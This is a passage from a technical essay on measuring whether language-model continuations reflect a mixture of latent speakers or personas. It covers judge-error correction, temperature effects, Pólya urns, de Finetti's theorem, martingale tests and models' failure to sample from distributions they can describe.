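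A judge model is cheaper. The judge in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) is given two persona descriptions and a response, and can answer that the response follows neither. Its instructions are to look for roles, expertise and topics, so it might well take a nautical subject as a sign that the speaker is a sailor. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also allows "mixed", "refusal" and "unclear" when classifying answers as focused on the present or the future. Ordinary GPT-4.1 gave many mixed answers and the fine-tuned versions gave few, a difference that a two-way choice would have hidden. A second judge agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.94, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. For the diary, the judge should see only the continuation, since otherwise it may label the original passage instead.

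Clustering requires no list of candidates. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) converts texts to vectors, groups similar vectors, and has a language model summarise each group as a persona. The tester has to choose the number of groups, and the texts in a group may share a subject rather than a speaker. More clusters also do not necessarily mean more varied texts. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) clustered 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models, letting the software choose the number of topics. The software found the most topics in the stories by GPT-3.5-turbo, the most repetitive of the three models. Most stories by the two older models fitted no coherent topic because they had too little in common.

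The fourth option is to score each continuation under descriptions of the candidates, as in the previous section. This requires the descriptions that sampling was meant to avoid, but it gives each candidate a weight instead of giving the continuation a single label. Suppose 100 continuations are so short that each gets weights of 0.73 for the sailor and 0.25 and 0.02 for the other two candidates. Assigning each continuation to its most likely author would count 100 sailors, whereas adding up the weights gives 73.

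The more similar the candidates are, the longer a continuation must be to tell them apart. If the true author's lead over a rival grows by 0.05 nats per token on average, it reaches 3 nats, or odds of 20 to 1, after 60 tokens. But the lead varies between continuations. If it is roughly normally distributed and the descriptions are accurate, its variance is twice its mean, so about 11% of 60-token continuations would still favour the wrong candidate. Reducing this to 5% takes about 110 tokens, and 1% takes about 220. If the discount of 0.22 from the earlier example applies, the 110 tokens become 500. Hamilton's stories stopped at 400 tokens, about 300 words, which would be enough to distinguish only some pairs of speakers.

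Identifying the speaker is harder when there are more candidates. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences picked the right one of 43 assigned personas only 32.6% of the time, though this was 14 times the chance rate. The speaker may also change partway through a very long continuation, so the tester should fix the length in advance.

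### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of sailors but also labels 20% of the others as sailors. A true share of 0.4 then appears as

$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.48.$$

To correct this, write s for the observed share, r for the rate at which the judge recognises sailors, and f for the rate at which it wrongly labels others as sailors. The true share t is

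$$t = \frac{s - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.48 - 0.2}{0.9 - 0.2} = 0.4.$$

This is the interview equation with the judge's verdict in place of the answer Yes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. With several candidates, the tester needs the judge's full table of correct and incorrect labels and solves a set of linear equations.

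The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. With 100 continuations, the observed 0.48 has a standard error of 0.05, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 0.07. The tester also has to estimate r and f from texts whose speakers are known. With 50 sailors and 50 others in that calibration set, the total error is about 0.09, and unlimited continuations would reduce it only to 0.05. Once the error is close to 0.05, labelling more calibration texts helps more than sampling more continuations.

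*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the judge recognised 60% of sailors and mislabelled 40% of the others, the denominator would be 0.2, and an error of 0.05 in the observed share would become an error of 0.25 in the corrected share. The corrected share can also be negative. With the better judge, an observed share of 0.15 gives −0.07, which means only that the data are consistent with no sailors.

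Judges are accurate on some tasks. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming that these rates stayed the same throughout. That assumption is risky when comparing models. If a post-trained model writes a more stereotyped sailor than its base model, the judge will recognise that sailor more often, so the tester needs a separate calibration set for each model.

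### Temperature and truncated sampling

Sampling software usually lets the user alter the model's probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as are needed for their total probability to reach p.

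Suppose the first token settles who the diarist is, with one possible token per candidate. The settings then change the shares as follows, with temperature applied before truncation:

| Setting | Sailor | Teacher | Teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.894 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |
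| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |

The settings in the last row are realistic, and they remove the teenager altogether. No number of continuations would bring the teenager back.

In this example, temperature acts on the persona weights themselves, because each persona has exactly one opening token. If the candidates can open in several ways, the effect is different. Say that the sailor has a weight of 0.4 and always opens with the same word, while the teacher has a weight of 0.6 spread evenly over ten words. Sharpening the weights at temperature 0.5 would lower the sailor's share to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 0.31. But the software sharpens tokens. The sailor's word has a probability of 0.4 and each of the teacher's words has 0.06, so the sailor's share becomes

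$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 10 \times 0.06^2} \approx 0.82.$$

The less likely author now writes four-fifths of the diaries, only because that author is more predictable. In real text, the same distortion occurs at every word that carries evidence about the author, so no general formula can recover the original weights from samples drawn at a low temperature.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also proves that applying temperature token by token is not equivalent to sharpening the distribution over whole texts. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling, which temperature does at every token and whole-text sharpening does only once. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two-token texts, in which the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the next token is *a* again 90% of the time, and after *b* both tokens are equally likely.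 At temperature 0.5, texts beginning with *b* have a total probability of 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of the four complete texts and rescaling once gives them only 0.213, because neither text beginning with *b* is very probable. If *a* and *b* stood for two speakers, sharpening whole texts would lower the second speaker's probability for being less predictable later on. The temperature at the first token cannot take that later unpredictability into account.

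Temperature can have a large effect on real stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a judge model label eight features of each story, including the main character's name, the place and the genre, and averaged the entropies of the labels. For one post-trained model, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, this average rose from 5.07 at temperature 0.6 to 7.39 at temperature 1, then fell to 6.41 at 1.1, perhaps because some stories were too garbled to label properly.

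### How varied the characters are

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four small post-trained models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story". A character called Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories and a lighthouse in 51.2%. At least one of eleven words, such as "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3%. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels.

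A character's share among samples is a poor guide to how common the character was in training. For the OLMo 3 models, whose training data are public, fewer than 4% of the stories used in post-training contained any of the eleven words.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured variety without a list of names. They computed the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i occurs c_i times among N characters, this is

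$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The chance that two characters from the same model shared a name averaged 7.3% across the models, as if each model chose equally among about 14 names. Forbidding each model its 20 most frequent names nearly eliminated matches on familiar names, but other names then became common. Google's Gemma, for example, used Hemlock 44 times. A tester who counted only the familiar names would have missed this. Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in only 12% of its stories, so its result was based on about 30 characters. This is why the share of "none of these" matters. When the model proposed several sets of names with probabilities and software drew one, matches fell by 89% on average.

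Springer and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves, post-training lowered the average entropy from 8.56 to 6.88, equivalent to at least a threefold drop in the number of equally common labels. The base models continued the opening words, whereas the post-trained models were asked for a story, so the contexts differed. But asking the post-trained models for several different stories at once did not make their stories as varied as those of the base models.

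They also fine-tuned models on stories by 8, 12 or 23 kinds of author, such as a pedant or a hopeless romantic. After ordinary fine-tuning, the authors in the output were more varied when those in the fine-tuning data were more varied. This suggests that a narrow range of speakers in post-training data can by itself narrow the range in a model's samples.

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to assign 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, to eight post-trained models and had them complete a personality questionnaire. The personas' answers were less varied than people's or varied in the wrong way, which they call "persona collapse". Coverage, the fraction of real respondents who had a simulated respondent close by, ranged from 0.06 to 0.80, and adding more personas barely raised it. In one role-playing model, 83.7% of the answers were the neutral middle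 option.

The personas could also be too far apart. In the models that followed their assigned traits most closely, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations; psychologists consider two a huge difference. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show that post-training causes the collapse. More detailed persona descriptions may not help either, since *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that they brought the models' internal activations closer together.

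How much a model's output varies between assigned personas is a different quantity from how much it varies between samples. In the seven model pairs that Zhou and colleagues studied, post-training multiplied the average effect of a stated persona attribute by between 0.76 and 4.96. A post-trained model can therefore respond more strongly to an assigned persona and still produce fewer kinds of speaker when none is assigned.

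### Variety of wording, opinion and speaker

Continuations can differ in their wording, in the views they express or in who is speaking, and one kind of variety can rise as another falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training. On creative writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the version trained to reason before answering, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting distinct phrases alone would have made the post-trained model seem more varied.

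Opinions followed a third pattern. On questions about contested values, the reasoning model's outputs lost 78% of their variety in meaning after the first stage of post-training, yet on balance they still contradicted each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or a single incoherent one. The measure of meaning compares sentence vectors, which can be close together for opposite statements, such as "The sea frightens me" and "The sea doesn't frighten me". The vectors can also be far apart for opinions that agree, such as a sailor's and a teacher's dislike of Sundays.

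Labelling errors can also look like variety. Brei and colleagues had seven open models each write three stories for each of 200 prompts, and used a judge model to classify the protagonists. One label recorded whether the protagonist's story was resolved at the end, and it was the same across all 21 stories for only 3% of the prompts. But even if all 21 protagonists were alike in this respect, a judge that mislabels one story in ten would give them a unanimous label only about 11% of the time.

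Measuring the variety of speakers requires knowing how much a single speaker varies. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and compared the introductions on seven linguistic features. Differences between personas accounted for 17% to 51% of the variation in style, depending on the model. The rest was between introductions by the same persona, and it made up most of the variation in seven of the eight models.

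## Whether varied continuations reveal a mixture of speakers

If 73 of 100 continuations of the diary sound like the sailor and 25 like the teacher, those counts may not be the model's weights on the two speakers. The best-known argument for interpreting varied continuations as a mixture of speakers comes from a parlour game.

### Twenty questions

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot in the first role. They argue that it never chooses an object and instead makes up each answer to agree with the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start could not do that. Shanahan and colleagues use the game to illustrate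 their idea of a superposition of characters. The chatbot's character, like the object, could still be any of those that fit the conversation so far.

Regeneration does show that nothing in the conversation had fixed the object. It is weaker evidence that the model had coherent weights over the possible objects, and a later experiment suggests that many models did not. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models, all now outdated, to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. For a player with a secret number,

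$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} p(\text{Yes to } i) = 1,$$

because exactly one of the ten guesses is right. An ideal superposition would give the same total, since the probability of Yes to 7 would be the weight on 7. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they said No to nearly everything. Three models came close to 1, but for at least one of them this was a coincidence. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from, 2.18 with three and 0.005 with forty.

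Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were estimating how likely a guess is to be right, and a guess at one of forty numbers is usually wrong. If the same model had to name its number, the probabilities of its possible answers would add up to 1. Asking the model to name its number and asking it to confirm a guess would then imply different weights for the same secret number.

Avoiding contradictions within one game is easier. In a version of twenty questions from *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a model is meant to pick a noun from a list and loses only if one of its answers contradicts an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided this in 95.5% of games, and the cheapest Gemini 2.0 model in 82.5%. A model can win without choosing a noun, as long as some noun on the list still fits its answers. Huang and colleagues ran a much longer game, with up to 250 questions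 comparing a secret object with others by size, weight or hardness. GPT-4o got through only 13.5% of these games without contradicting itself. When they told it the object at every question and supplied the correct rankings, it still got through only 27.5%, so most of the contradictions must have had a cause other than the lack of a fixed secret.

### A secret kept in hidden reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues note in passing that a chatbot could easily keep a secret if it wrote the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, using models that reason before they reply. In Hangman, the model chooses a word and the other player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was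 a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other.

Chat software normally discards a model's reasoning after each turn. Four open models passed between 2% and 12% of the time under that condition, and between 82% and 98% of the time when the software kept the reasoning. A short private note that the model rewrote after every turn worked about as well for three of the four. Keeping the reasoning helped less reliably in a second game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. It raised one model's pass rate from 14% to 82%, but another's only from 12% to 16%.

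Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model whose only input is the public conversation cannot be certain to stay consistent with a secret word. Suppose the board shows "_a_" and both "cat" and "car" still fit. If the next guess is T, a host with "cat" must accept it and a host with "car" must reject it. The model has the same input in both cases, so its reply has the same distribution and cannot be certain to be right in both. The model's games can still have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host who drew a word at the start. This happens if it accepts T with a probability equal to the total weight of the remaining words that contain T, and treats later guesses the same way. The two can then be told apart only by copying or regenerating a conversation.

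The results of sampling continuations depend on whether the software also resamples the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning specifies a sailor as the speaker, regenerating only the visible text will produce a sailor every time. A tester who holds the reasoning fixed will therefore miss the variety of speakers that comes from the reasoning.

### Three explanations for the same variety

If a model without hidden reasoning continues the diary differently each time, it may be uncertain about who is speaking. It may also be imitating a single speaker whose output varies, such as a teacher who writes about school on some days and a sailing holiday on others. Or the model may have picked an early word by chance, such as "deck", which made more nautical words likely simply because texts tend to stay on their subject.

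A model's earlier output influences what it generates next. *Penalty Decoding*, a 2023 paper on text generation, describes an extreme form of this called the self-reinforcement effect, in which a phrase becomes more likely to recur each time the model repeats it. According to the paper, the effect is strong when the software always picks the most likely token, and random sampling greatly reduces it.

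### Two utterances from one continuation

A single word per continuation cannot separate these explanations, but a second utterance can rule out some of them. Suppose two speakers have equal weight and each utterance is either "aye" or "nay". One speaker says "aye" 90% of the time and the other 10%. The first utterance is then "aye" half the time, as it would be with a single speaker who says "aye" 50% of the time.

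If the same speaker talks twice, either member of the pair says the same thing both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for the single speaker. With 100 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.05, so a tester would be unlikely to confuse the two.

More generally, let θ be a speaker's probability of saying "aye", and let μ be its average over the speakers, using their weights. Then

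$$p(\text{agree}) = \mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first two terms are what one speaker with the average habit would give. The excess over that is twice the variance of the habit across speakers, so the test measures how much the speakers differ as well as showing whether there is more than one. Here the variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the excess is 0.32. If the speakers said "aye" 60% and 40% of the time, the excess would be only 0.02, and it would take about 2,500 continuations for that to equal two standard errors.

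Like the paired interview questions, the test cannot rule out a single speaker who likes to repeat things. It also cannot rule out a process with no speaker.

### The Pólya urn

A Pólya urn starts with one ball marked "aye" and one marked "nay". Someone draws a ball at random, reads it out, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. Nobody has chosen anything in advance, and the probabilities for each draw depend only on the earlier draws. The first draw is "aye" with probability 1/2, and if it is, the second is "aye" with probability 2/3.

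The order of the draws turns out not to matter. The probability of "aye, aye, nay" is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of "aye, nay, aye" is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. This is also what one gets by choosing a speaker whose θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and letting that speaker talk three times:

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

The match holds for every sequence, regardless of length. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives the general result that averaging over a speaker's unknown θ produces exactly the predictions of a Pólya urn when θ has a beta distribution (one of a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1).

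Allowing fractions of a ball makes it possible to imitate the two speakers above. An urn that starts with 9/32 of a ball of each kind gives these probabilities of another "aye":

| Process | At the start | After one "aye" | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker, 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two speakers, 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Urn starting with 9/32 of each ball | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
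| Urn starting with one of each ball | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The two speakers and the 9/32 urn agree exactly for any three utterances and differ only from the fourth. Even then, the difference is not between a mixture and something else. The urn has the statistics of a different mixture, whose speakers mostly have values of θ near 0 or 1. Conversely, a rule with no speakers in it can reproduce the pair perfectly. If d is the number of ayes so far minus the number of nays, the rule is to say "aye" with probability

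$$\frac{0.9 \times 9^d + 0.1}{9^d + 1}.$$

### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if shuffling it never changes its probability, so that only the numbers of ayes and nays matter. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws. For a sequence of n utterances with k ayes,

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, d\pi(\theta),$$

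where π is a distribution over speakers' habits. The theorem also holds for more than two possible utterances, with a list of probabilities in place of θ.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable π exists, but not that anything in the process corresponds to it. We can describe an exchangeable sequence as the output of a hidden speaker chosen at the start, or as a process in which each utterance depends only on the earlier ones. Both descriptions predict the same data, so no amount of sampled output can decide between them. The theorem requires an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever. For example, two cards marked "aye" and "nay", dealt one after the other, are exchangeable, but no mixture of speakers could produce two utterances that always disagree.

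An experimenter who can change the record is better able to tell a speaker chosen in advance from an urn. If the experimenter secretly replaces the first "aye" with "nay", the speaker carries on as before, but the urn gains a "nay" ball in place of an "aye" ball, which changes the probabilities of its later draws. A language model without hidden reasoning behaves like the urn, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the context, so changing an early word changes the probabilities of later ones. This supports the claim by Shanahan and colleagues that the model makes no secret choice. The model can still be a mixture over speakers, because that is a claim about the probabilities of whole continuations, which an urn can satisfy without a secret choice.

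If later text follows chance early words exactly as much as they are evidence about the speaker, "uncertainty over speakers" and "following early words" describe the same distribution. If it follows them more strongly, the two phrases describe different distributions. Suppose an urn starts with one "aye" ball and one "nay" ball, each draw adds another ball of the kind drawn, and the chance of drawing each kind is proportional to the square of its count. After one "aye", another has probability 4/5. The probability of "aye, aye, nay" is then 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while "aye, nay, aye" has probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05. Because order matters, no mixture of speakers who each choose words independently with fixed probabilities could produce these probabilities. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* describes a model of recommendations in which every click eventually goes to one item if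 reinforcement grows faster than in proportion to past clicks.

### The martingale condition

Checking every reordering of a long sequence is impractical, so researchers usually test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale condition. Take the model's current prediction for the next utterance. Then let the model generate an utterance, add it to the context and predict again. The new prediction will usually differ, but its average over everything the model might have generated must equal the old one:

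$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(z_{n+2}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_{n+1}) \,\big|\, z_1,\dots,z_n\big] = p(z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

In the ordinary urn, the prediction after one "aye" is 2/3. The next draw raises it to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 1/2 with probability 1/3, so the average is still 2/3. In the urn that squares its numbers, the prediction after one "aye" is 0.80, but the urn's own next draw raises the average prediction to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) calls this an introspective hallucination, because the model's predictions shift on average although it has received no new information.

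The same idea applies to beliefs about questions of fact. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which reasoning will shift that belief. A Bayesian reasoner's initial belief would not predict this direction.

### Martingale tests on language models

Falck and colleagues gave language models a list of random draws, told them that the draws were independent and came from one distribution, and had them continue the list. In the simplest version, the list was 50 zeros and ones, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of a one. The researchers sampled 200 continuations for each setting. One check compared the averages of the first and second halves of the continuations. Another compared the products of nearby draws, which depend on the same correlation as the aye-and-nay test. For both checks, they compared the results with the range of values that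 a proper Bayesian predictor would give.

Most models stayed within that range when the continuations were half as long as the original list, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models left the range more often when the continuations were twice as long. With numbers from a bell curve instead of zeros and ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at one setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated at others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. Falck and colleagues conclude that the models' learning from context is not Bayesian.

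Some drift is expected over long continuations because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a model with a small chance of slipping at each step will probably slip somewhere. At 1% a step, the chance of at least one slip over 100 steps is 63%. GPT-3, which had no instruction training, did better on the sequences of zeros and ones than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may be responsible for the decline. If so, continuations from a base model are a safer guide to a mixture of speakers than those from a chatbot.

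Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the exact test but measure how much worse this makes their predictions. They showed two Qwen2.5 models 256 zeros and ones and compared the models' predictions for the next digit with the correct Bayesian predictions. Expected loss was higher than the Bayesian loss by 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. With few examples, the models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies observed so far. These results are compatible with Falck and colleagues' findings. An error of 0.02 bits hardly matters for one prediction, but if it persisted it would add up to 2 bits over 100 draws, and sampling a long continuation also feeds each error back into the context.

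Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test in a setting closer to ordinary use by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly within one context. The average probabilities of the options drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with five sampled in separate contexts removed most of the drift.

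The settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On a set of common-sense questions, the most probable option was right 50% of the time without the five starting answers and 78% with them, and asking once also gave 78%. Kim and colleagues add that a stable average does not prove that the martingale condition holds. For the urn that squares its numbers, for example, the probability of "aye" averaged over many runs from the start is 0.5 at every step, even though each run is moving towards producing only one answer.

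### Predictive Monte Carlo

De Finetti's theorem also suggests a way to measure π. In an exchangeable sequence, the share of ayes in one very long continuation reveals the θ behind it. Predictive Monte Carlo uses this fact to find the distribution of θ from generated text alone:

1. Give the model a context and sample a long continuation.
2. Calculate the hidden quantity from the completed sequence, for example as the share of ayes.
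3. Repeat many times from the same context and plot the results.

The shares would cluster around 0.1 and 0.9 for the two speakers, with half the continuations in each group. They would cluster around 0.5 for the single speaker and spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the urn with one ball of each kind. With 100 utterances per continuation, the standard error of each share is at most 0.05, so the groups would be easy to see. Counting characters follows the same logic, except that a reader labels each continuation with the character who appears in it instead of calculating a share.

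Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tested the method on small transformers they had trained themselves, so they knew the correct answer. Each training sequence came from a hidden rule drawn at random from a known prior. In one case, the sequences were made of zeros and ones, and the rule was θ, the probability of a one, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Given 5 ones and 27 zeros, the model produced continuations whose shares of ones closely followed the correct posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18. Given an empty context, it produced continuations whose shares followed the prior. This second result is attractive for measuring speakers because likelihood scoring cannot supply a model's own prior.

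When Aswadi and colleagues trained models on sequences from only a few hidden rules, the models learned those particular rules. With many rules, the models behaved as if any rule of the same kind were possible. For sequences of draws from 12 symbols, the posteriors recovered from long continuations showed this change, but a comparison of predictions after the same short contexts did not. Different posteriors can give the same next-step predictions, as the two speakers and the 9/32 urn do for three utterances.

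Results were less clear for contexts unlike the training data. A model trained on eight linear relationships gave the correct posterior for data from one of the eight. For data from a new relationship, the recovered posterior matched neither the one expected if only the eight relationships were possible nor the one expected if any relationship was. Aswadi and colleagues cannot tell whether the model had some third posterior or its continuations were too far from exchangeable for the method to work.

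That doubt applies to all trained networks, because none is exactly exchangeable. Statisticians have shown that weaker conditions are enough, such as the sequence becoming exchangeable in the long run, which the martingale condition guarantees. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found violations of the martingale condition in TabPFN, a widely used network for predicting entries in tables. *Position* (2025), a paper on networks of this type, found a small violation in the first few steps and none afterwards.

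Fortini and colleagues therefore prove a result under still weaker conditions, which allow small drifts in opposite directions to cancel out. It also avoids sampling. If g_k is the model's probability of a one after k observations, the posterior for θ after n observations is approximately a bell curve centred on g_n with variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2\,(g_k - g_{k-1})^2.$$

The more the predictions still change late in the sequence, the less certain θ is. For a small transformer trained on zeros and ones, the curve closely matched the correct posterior after 200 observations, and the checks were consistent with the conditions.

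Nobody has yet validated predictive Monte Carlo for the speakers in a large language model, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method transfers. As an intermediate step, they propose training a small transformer on a known mixture of personas and tracking its posterior as it receives examples of bad behaviour.

Even when long continuations fall into clear groups, the groups may not correspond to different speakers. Continuations from the urn that squares its numbers also form two groups, one nearly all ayes and the other nearly all nays. A tester who saw only the late utterances would wrongly infer two speakers who never vary. Such speakers would be consistent from the start, whereas the urn's second utterance matches its first only 80% of the time. Comparing early utterances with late ones can therefore reveal reinforcement that doesn't show up in a final count.

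### Why natural text weakens the inference

The sentences of a diary are not exchangeable, because shuffling them makes the text much less probable. "Dear diary" belongs at the start, and a storm comes before its damage. De Finetti's theorem therefore does not guarantee a mixture of speakers who produce independent utterances. The martingale test is also no longer meaningful, since the next sentence and the tenth have different distributions even if the author's identity is known. A model would fail the test for correctly predicting "Dear diary" at the top of the page and not further down.

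Another version of the theorem applies to sequences in which each item depends on the one before. If the probability of a sequence depends only on its first item and on how often each item follows each other item, and if every item keeps recurring, the sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, which are processes whose next step depends only on the current state. Aswadi and colleagues recovered the correct posteriors for such chains too, though less precisely. This version of the theorem does not cover longer-range dependence, such as a sentence in a diary that depends on something from three pages earlier.

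The parts of a text can also agree for more reasons than in the aye-and-nay example. They may share a subject, as with the teacher's ferry trip mentioned earlier, or a mood. Two sentences may both be gloomy because the author is a gloomy person or because it is raining. The hidden quantity that a long continuation reveals could therefore be the author, the subject, the mood or the genre, and the statistics alone don't determine which. A novel may also change speakers halfway through, in which case a continuation has no single speaker to reveal.

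A tester can get closer to exchangeable data by choosing the units carefully. Chlon and colleagues distinguish orderings that leave a task unchanged from those that alter its meaning, and only the first kind should make no difference to a Bayesian predictor. The diarist's answers to unrelated questions, put in random order, are much closer to exchangeable than consecutive sentences are. A link between such answers is less likely to come from the subject matter, though it could still come from a mood or a habit of the model.

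One martingale test still works in natural text, because it concerns the weights on speakers rather than the words. As the earlier "deck" example showed, sampling more text from a mixture leaves the average posterior unchanged, and this holds whether or not order matters. Suppose likelihood scoring gives the sailor 0.73 for the diary, but the average is 0.85 when the same diary is extended many times by fifty sampled words. The scores are then not the posterior of the distribution the model samples from. The test requires unaltered sampling and a complete set of candidate speakers. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a readout that returned 0.73 for every text would also pass.

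## Why models can describe distributions that they cannot sample

Counting the characters in a model's continuations assumes that its samples vary as much as its information justifies. Samples from post-trained models often vary too little, even when the task is only to pick a number. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls. It answered 42 in 78% of them. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common answer was 37, at 52%. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, the model answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time.

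### Sampling from a stated distribution

The main experiment used five target distributions, each stated in the prompt, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Eight versions of the prompt asked for one draw per call. One made only that request, another also reported how biased the model's earlier answers had been, and another supplied 20 examples in the right proportions. The average total variation distance from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across these versions. Two further versions asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 draws or as a probability for each option, and the distance was only 0.03 for both.

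A model that always gives the most likely answer misses the target distribution by one minus that answer's probability, which is 0.3 for the 70/30 target and 0.54 on average over the five targets. GPT-4o missed by 0.52 with the plain prompt, so it was doing almost exactly this. It chose A in all 200 calls, and when Jang and colleagues swapped the two probabilities, it chose B in all 200. The model evidently used the probabilities, but it treated them as indicating which answer was correct.

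The sampling software supplies the randomness, so the network's being deterministic does not explain the failure. The network only has to assign the A and B tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 nats in log probability. GPT-4o's difference was 14.75 nats, compared with 6.5 when the prompt mentioned no distribution. Temperature divides this difference, so reducing it to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

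One of the eight prompts spelled out a standard algorithm: think of a random number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o only wrote down values of u from 0.23 to 0.65, so its answer was always A. When Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, put a genuinely random u into the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters turned it into draws that passed statistical tests. The models could carry out the algorithm but couldn't generate a suitably random u.

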